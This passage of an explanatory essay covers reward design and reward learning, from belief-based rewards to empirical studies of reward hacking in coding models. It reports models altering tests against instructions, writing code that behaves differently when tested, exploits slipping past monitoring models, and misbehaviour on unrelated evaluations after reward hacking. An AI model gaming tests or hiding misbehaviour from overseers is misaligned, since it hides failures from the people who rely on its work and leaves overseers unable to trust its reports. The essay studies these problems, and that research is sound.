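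Nobody has a full list of a real person's features, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute for the true belief model that doesn't require one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows. If it is also complete, it can replace the true one. One way to get coverage is to find a linear map from the model's features to the person's features that also matches the person's beliefs about the records. A larger set of features is more likely to cover a given person's, but the model then needs more varied records to be complete.

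They suggest building such models from large AI models. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to translate the internal activity of language models into features that people can understand, and this translation is also linear. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper reports no experiments that support it. The designer would no longer have to list the evaluator's features, but would still need good reason to think that the AI model's features cover them and that the estimated beliefs are right.

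### When the learner's model is inexact

The learning system may also see only part of the world. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has histories of actions and observations but never sees the hidden states. It estimates a POMDP from these histories, uses it to calculate a belief about the hidden state at each step, and fits a belief-based reward to people's comparisons. Errors in the estimated POMDP cause errors in the beliefs, which affect the learned reward.

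Their main result assumes that:

- The numbers of states, actions and observations are finite, and the transition and observation probabilities have a known mathematical form with unknown parameters.
- The learner knows the initial probabilities of the states, and its estimated parameters are close to the true ones.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.
- People compare histories by their expected returns under the correct beliefs, with the same kind of random error as in RLHF.
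- The world forgets its past quickly enough, so that errors in the beliefs don't build up.

The last condition is (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1. The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of the next state from any two current states under the same action. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to the next state, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. The number κ_Φ is the same measure for the observations from different states. If α is the left side of the condition, the expected error in the belief is at most 1/(1 − α) times a quantity proportional to the errors in the estimated parameters.

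The original cleaning robot meets the forgetting condition because the room is dirty every morning whatever happened the day before, so κ_P is 1 and α is 0. The robot with two unknown commands doesn't meet it, because whether A is Clean or Cover never changes, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when the agent is missing a fixed fact about the world.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the error in the reward weights is at most

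√d / (ρ√N) + T·b·ε / √ζ + r√ζ

In this bound, d is the number of reward features, N is the number of comparisons and T is the length of each history. The average error in the beliefs is ε, and b and r limit the sizes of the features and the weights. ζ keeps the calculation stable, and ρ measures how informative the comparisons are in the worst case. With the recommended ζ, the last two terms shrink roughly in proportion to √ε, so cutting the belief error to a quarter roughly halves them. More comparisons reduce only the first term.

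The bound gets much weaker as histories get longer, because ρ can shrink exponentially with T. With the values from one of the paper's experiments, ρ is about 0.1 for histories of 10 steps. For 100 steps it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes the first term about 50 million times larger. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately in simulations. When they introduced small errors into models with 20 states, the error in the beliefs rose at first and then levelled off, as predicted. Larger model errors caused proportionally larger belief errors. In a test of their method for estimating POMDPs, the typical error fell to 42% of its initial value after 20 rounds. They selected the five models for this test by checking that each was likely to meet the theorem's conditions, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work on other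 models.

To test the reward estimates, the researchers set the belief error directly and varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000. More comparisons reduced the error in the reward, and larger belief errors generally increased it. The simulated evaluator always judged histories by the correct beliefs, so the test doesn't show how the estimates would fare if a picture over the lens could fool the evaluator.

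## Does a correct reward function matter for trained systems?

The methods so far are all meant to find the right reward function, whether by writing it, searching for it or learning it from people. Turner now thinks this is the wrong aim for trained systems. He withdrew his 2019 argument about camera images because in it he had treated a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. He sees rewards instead as inputs to a process that changes a neural network, and considers what the trained network wants, if anything, a separate question.

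### What a single update does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights. Many systems learn by a policy-gradient method, which in its simplest form repeats four steps:

1. The network turns the history h into a probability π(a | h) for each action, and the system picks an action a at random with these probabilities.
2. The training process receives a reward r.
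3. For each weight, the process calculates how a small increase in that weight would change log π(a | h), the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to this result, multiplied by r and by a constant α, the learning rate.

In symbols, the update is θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | h), where θ is the list of weights. The reward r only sets the size of the change and its sign, which is why Turner, in the retraction, compares it to a learning rate for each piece of data.

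Suppose the cleaning robot gets 1 point for each clean-looking image. It covers the lens with probability p and otherwise cleans. Its policy has a single weight x, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and α is 1. Step 4 then raises x by r(1 − p) after a day of Cover and lowers it by rp after a day of Clean. If p starts at 0.01, a day of Cover raises it to 0.026, while a successful day of Clean lowers it to 0.0099. An unsuccessful day of Clean leaves p unchanged because r is 0.

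The expected rise in x is 0.2p(1 − p) a day. If x rose by exactly this amount each day, the robot would take about 540 days to reach a 50% chance of covering the lens. Starting from p = 0.001, it would take about 5,060 days. A robot that never tried Cover would keep cleaning.

The optimal policy for this reward is to cover the lens every day, but the robot's behaviour in its first year depends much more on its starting habits. This supports Turner's view. But if the robot sometimes tries Cover and training lasts long enough, the error in the reward does eventually lead it to cover the lens.

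In a large network, the same weights affect behaviour in many situations, so an update after one action also changes what the system does in others. Giving the robot a reward of 1 for a day of cleaning might strengthen either a tendency to remove dirt or a tendency to brush whatever area the camera shows. Which one it strengthens depends on the computations that led to the action, and the reward function contains no information about those.

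### Turner's case against two separate problems

Alignment researchers often divide their task into outer alignment (finding the right objective) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue exactly that objective). In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner argues that neither is necessary. He thinks the first is harder than the original problem and that the second may be too.

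Turner's first objection is that this plan would produce a robot that cares about its designer's verdict on the room instead of the room itself. Such a robot has a reason to search for mistakes in the verdict, so the designer has to make one that a capable system can't exploit. He is 95% confident that any such objective for a real-world task will give some high scores for reasons unrelated to the task. He would rather train a system that cares about clean rooms directly, so that no part of it works against the grader.

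He then argues that a training signal needn't resemble the goal it produces. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, although nobody values lifted paws. The treat would be wrong as a description of what the trainer wants, but it still helps the dog learn to stand.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain's reward circuits respond to things like sugar, yet people come to care about their friends, their country and the welfare of dogs. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't maximising any signal in his brain. Turner concludes that human values have only ever arisen in minds that did not adopt their reward circuits' "objective", and that a plan requiring perfect inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced those values.

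This evidence is suggestive, but it covers a single species, whose reward circuits evolved together with the rest of its brain and its way of raising children. One of Turner's own examples is also evidence against this view. Doctors placed an electrode in a woman's brain to treat chronic pain, and she found that she could use it to produce intense pleasure. For two years she neglected her family and her health while she used it this way. Turner cites the case to show that human reward circuits would make a terrible objective, but it also shows that direct access to reward can overwhelm values a person already has.

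Turner's view makes the designer's job smaller in one respect. A very capable system could prevent further updates or choose its own, so he thinks the rewards matter most in the early and middle stages of training. The designer of the cleaning robot would therefore need good rewards only for the situations that come up in training, and could keep pictures out of the room. But the robot may find a picture later, and what it does then depends on how its training generalises. Turner regards predicting and controlling this generalisation as the central unsolved problem of alignment.

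### A better or worse reward

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of this but thinks a reward function can still represent the designer's intention well or badly. If a programmer wants a system to do X and it ends up trying to do something else, the reward function may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or it may have rewarded the right behaviour and the system acquired the wrong motive anyway. If a function already rewards exactly the behaviour the programmer wants, Byrnes expects that replacing it with one that sometimes rewards other behaviour would only make things worse.

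The dog is an exception to this, since the treats for lifting its paws help. The forgetful robot with two unknown commands is another, since it did best with a reward for dirty-looking images. Byrnes's claim is more convincing for a system that can already do the task and doesn't need intermediate rewards or a workaround for poor memory.

Turner replied that it would be clearer to say that the training process rewarded a bad action in a particular situation. The disagreement here is partly about words, since both would call it a mistake to give the robot a point during training for covering its lens. They differ more on whether a designer should look for a function that is also right in situations that training never reaches.

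In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why a correct reward may not be enough for agents that plan. Such an agent compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and this estimate may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. Many people avoid an addictive drug that their reward circuits would respond to strongly, because their learned values count against it. Some even take medication that blocks the reward. A programmer whose agent did the same could not rely on the reward function to predict what it would try to do. The reward arrives only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function.

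### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Observation-based, ordinary history-based and state-based rewards are all behaviorist by this definition. He contrasts them with rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent, such as rewards for curiosity and, he thinks, human social instincts.

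He expects behaviorist rewards to produce systems that seem cooperative while they wait for a chance to misbehave. An overseer can penalize only the lies they catch, so a penalty for lying has the same effect as a penalty for getting caught lying. The system occasionally gets away with something small, is rewarded for the result, and learns that breaking rules unobserved is generally a good idea.

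For example, suppose the designer checks the cleaning robot's lens on one random day in ten. Clean-looking images still earn 1, but if the designer finds the lens covered, the robot gets −2 for that day. Cover now averages 0.7, as it did when the picture sometimes slipped, so Clean is better at 0.8. But if the robot can tell in the morning that the designer is coming, it can clean on those days and cover the lens on the others. This earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

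A state-based reward with access to the true condition of the room every day would leave no such gap. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to the rewards that people can compute, which miss some misbehaviour. It is also a prediction about a future AI that learns roughly the way he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating text.

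Byrnes's account of the brain includes something close to a belief-based reward. A circuit that detects spiders can respond to a large spider in view, but it cannot directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. If only visible spiders produced a penalty, a person could learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also predicts the circuit's response from the person's thoughts, so that believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. This is a hypothesis about neuroscience, and a designer who wanted to copy the mechanism would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

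### From the robot hand to contradictory tests

A well-known early example of a reward that captured only appearances comes from 2017, when researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned its own version of Cover, moving between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to grasp it.

Language models that write software provide more evidence. Their training often rewards code that passes a set of tests, although the intended result is code that does what the task describes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass the tests without doing the task as described. They changed the tests for established programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if they found a flawed test, so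 any model that passed had disobeyed its instructions.

| Type of task | Change to the tests | How often GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to large programs | one expected answer altered | 76% |
| Repairs to large programs | a contradictory test added | 54% |
| Single functions | one expected answer altered | 2.9% |
| Single functions | a contradictory test added | 1% |

Some models altered the tests against instructions, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. Stronger models generally did this more often, although newer Claude models did it less than an older one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

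Small changes to the set-up had large effects. Looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 1% to 92% on the single functions with a contradictory test, without significantly changing how well models did on the original tasks. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate on the repairs from 54% to 9%, but this made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

A system whose only goal was to pass tests would have no reason to behave so differently because of a sentence in its instructions. In this respect, the results fit Turner's view that the number used in training doesn't simply become the trained system's goal. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to complete a task from wanting the reward itself, and he puts almost everything observed in language models so far in the first category. But he has conceded that these models, unlike a robot trained from scratch, were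 trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that training could strengthen a desire for reward.

Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show that flawed rewards caused the behaviour. Anthropic has made that connection for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which occasionally wrote code to suit particular tests. A person replying to Byrnes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* quoted the company's explanation that this came from "reward hacking" during reinforcement learning. The same person objected to using that term for every failure to follow a specification, because language models also learn what a task requires from their prompts.

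*ImpossibleBench* also shows that an exploit can be hard to recognise even from a complete record. Zhong and colleagues asked two other language models to read transcripts of successful attempts and identify the cheating. The models caught 86–89% of it on the single functions, but only 42–65% on the repairs. In one case, a model accepted the explanation that a change kept the program compatible with older settings, although the change contradicted the task.

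Suppose that during training a monitor sets the reward to 0 for every exploit it catches, and every other exploit earns 1. An exploit then earns 0.58 on average if the monitor catches 42% of them, and 0.35 if it catches 65%. Training would still favour exploits over honest work on any task where honest attempts succeed less than 58% of the time in the first case, or 35% in the second. This is close to Byrnes's worry about penalties for getting caught. The actual detection rate could also fall as the system learned which exploits the monitor missed.

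### Training on tests with known weaknesses

A more direct test is to train models on a flawed reward and compare them with models trained the same way without the flaw. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic had reported that learning to exploit tests led its own models to misbehave elsewhere, and the researchers wanted to find out whether the same would happen in models whose weights are public.

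Researchers trained four models on programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The reward gave up to 4 points for the test results and 1 for setting out the model's reasoning in the required format. It didn't depend on how the program passed.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most of their runs. The policy received the instruction as part of its history, but the reward function did not depend on it, and over many updates the reward affected the models' behaviour more than the instruction did. This supports Byrnes's claim that it matters whether the reward function rewards the behaviour the designer wants.

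In another version, the researchers left the weaknesses out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing those weaknesses. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit the tests, but both GPT-OSS models did not. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt from the first version, all four models learned to exploit the tests.

The researchers then measured misbehaviour on six unrelated evaluations. The table gives the results for models that learned from the documents alone. The second column of numbers is for Frame Colleague, the evaluation that contributed most to the average.

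| Model | Run | Average rate of misbehaviour | Rate on Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion weights | 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo, 7 billion weights | 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo, 32 billion weights | 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo, 32 billion weights | 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Models that exploited tests often went on to misbehave elsewhere, but the effect was inconsistent. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than the same model trained without the weaknesses. The evidence was weaker for the smaller one, because it became somewhat worse even when trained without them. In the accidental combination, three models misbehaved more than before, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved less. Reading the documents made two of the four models worse before they had received any reward.

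This part of the results supports Turner. The two runs of each Olmo model used the same reward function and differed in their random seed, yet the smaller model's rates on Frame Colleague were 65% and 39%. Some of that difference may come from the researchers choosing by hand which stage of each run to evaluate, soon after the exploits had peaked. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the reward function alone whether the behaviour would spread, or how far.

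Golechha and colleagues also found cases in which a model reasoned in writing towards an honest solution but then wrote a program that exploited the tests. This seemed to happen more often when training included a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A grader that relied on the written reasoning to find exploits would have missed these cases.

### Grading how the work was done

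An obvious response is to let the reward depend on more of the record. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) says that rewards for coding models are typically based on a yes-or-no result, and proposes giving partial rewards for sequences of actions. One of its schemes rewards a model for alternating between edits and tests. Another rewards going straight from editing to submission and penalises testing, so two attempts that end with identical code can earn different rewards. These rewards encourage a way of working, and the paper calls their point values relatively arbitrary.

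Developers have begun to use richer records in large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a family of language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi. For some tasks, the reward is the test result multiplied by two scores from a grader, which inspects the code, the results of running it and the record of the attempt. An attempt that fails the tests still gets 0, whatever scores the grader gives it.

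Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, compared training with and without such a grader. The model makes 16 attempts at each task. With test results alone, each attempt has a reward R of 1 or 0, and the update uses its advantage, R minus the average for the group. In the full method, a language model also reads all the attempts, inspects and runs code, and ranks those that passed. Each passing attempt gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

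(1 − average R) × f / (average f among passing attempts)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 under both methods. With factors from the paper's settings, the passing attempts might compare as follows:

| Passing attempt | Quality factor | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
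| Slightly worse | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Serious faults | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

If the grader confirms that the last attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets the reward to 0. Only three attempts then count as passes, and the last attempt's advantage falls from 0.75 to −0.19, so training makes such attempts less likely instead of more likely. In this case, the direction of the update depends on the reward function's input.

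With tests alone, the model's success rate on a set of long programming tasks fell from 58.5% at step 20 of training to 50.2% at step 28, and the researchers stopped the run. With the grader, the success rate was 62.2% at step 28 and later peaked at 63.4%. A different language model rated the quality of the work on 30 tasks without being told which method had produced the code. The average scores at step 28 were 3.70 with tests alone and 4.03 with the grader.

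Dong and colleagues come close to directly comparing grading results with grading whole attempts, but their grader judged the final code as well as the process, and they don't report how often each model exploited the tests. They show that a richer reward can make a model more successful and its code better, but not that it makes the model more honest.

A further experiment in the same paper supports Turner's point that rewards are inputs to a learning process. The researchers reduced the advantages of the weaker passing attempts without increasing those of the others to compensate. The success rate at step 28 was 56.2%, compared with 62.2% for the full method, and after 30 steps the model's attempts in training had grown to an average of 114,100 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with 69,900. Both versions used the same rule to rank passing attempts and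 kept the same ratios between their advantages. They differed in the balance between encouraging successes and discouraging failures, which is unrelated to what anyone wants from the code.

Dong and colleagues also show that their method is equivalent to an ordinary update with altered rewards. In the example above, the best attempt would get a reward of 1.27, although no attempt can do better than pass. They describe these altered rewards as "optimization signals, not replacements for the binary outcome labels", and they still use the tests and the grader to decide which attempts to encourage.
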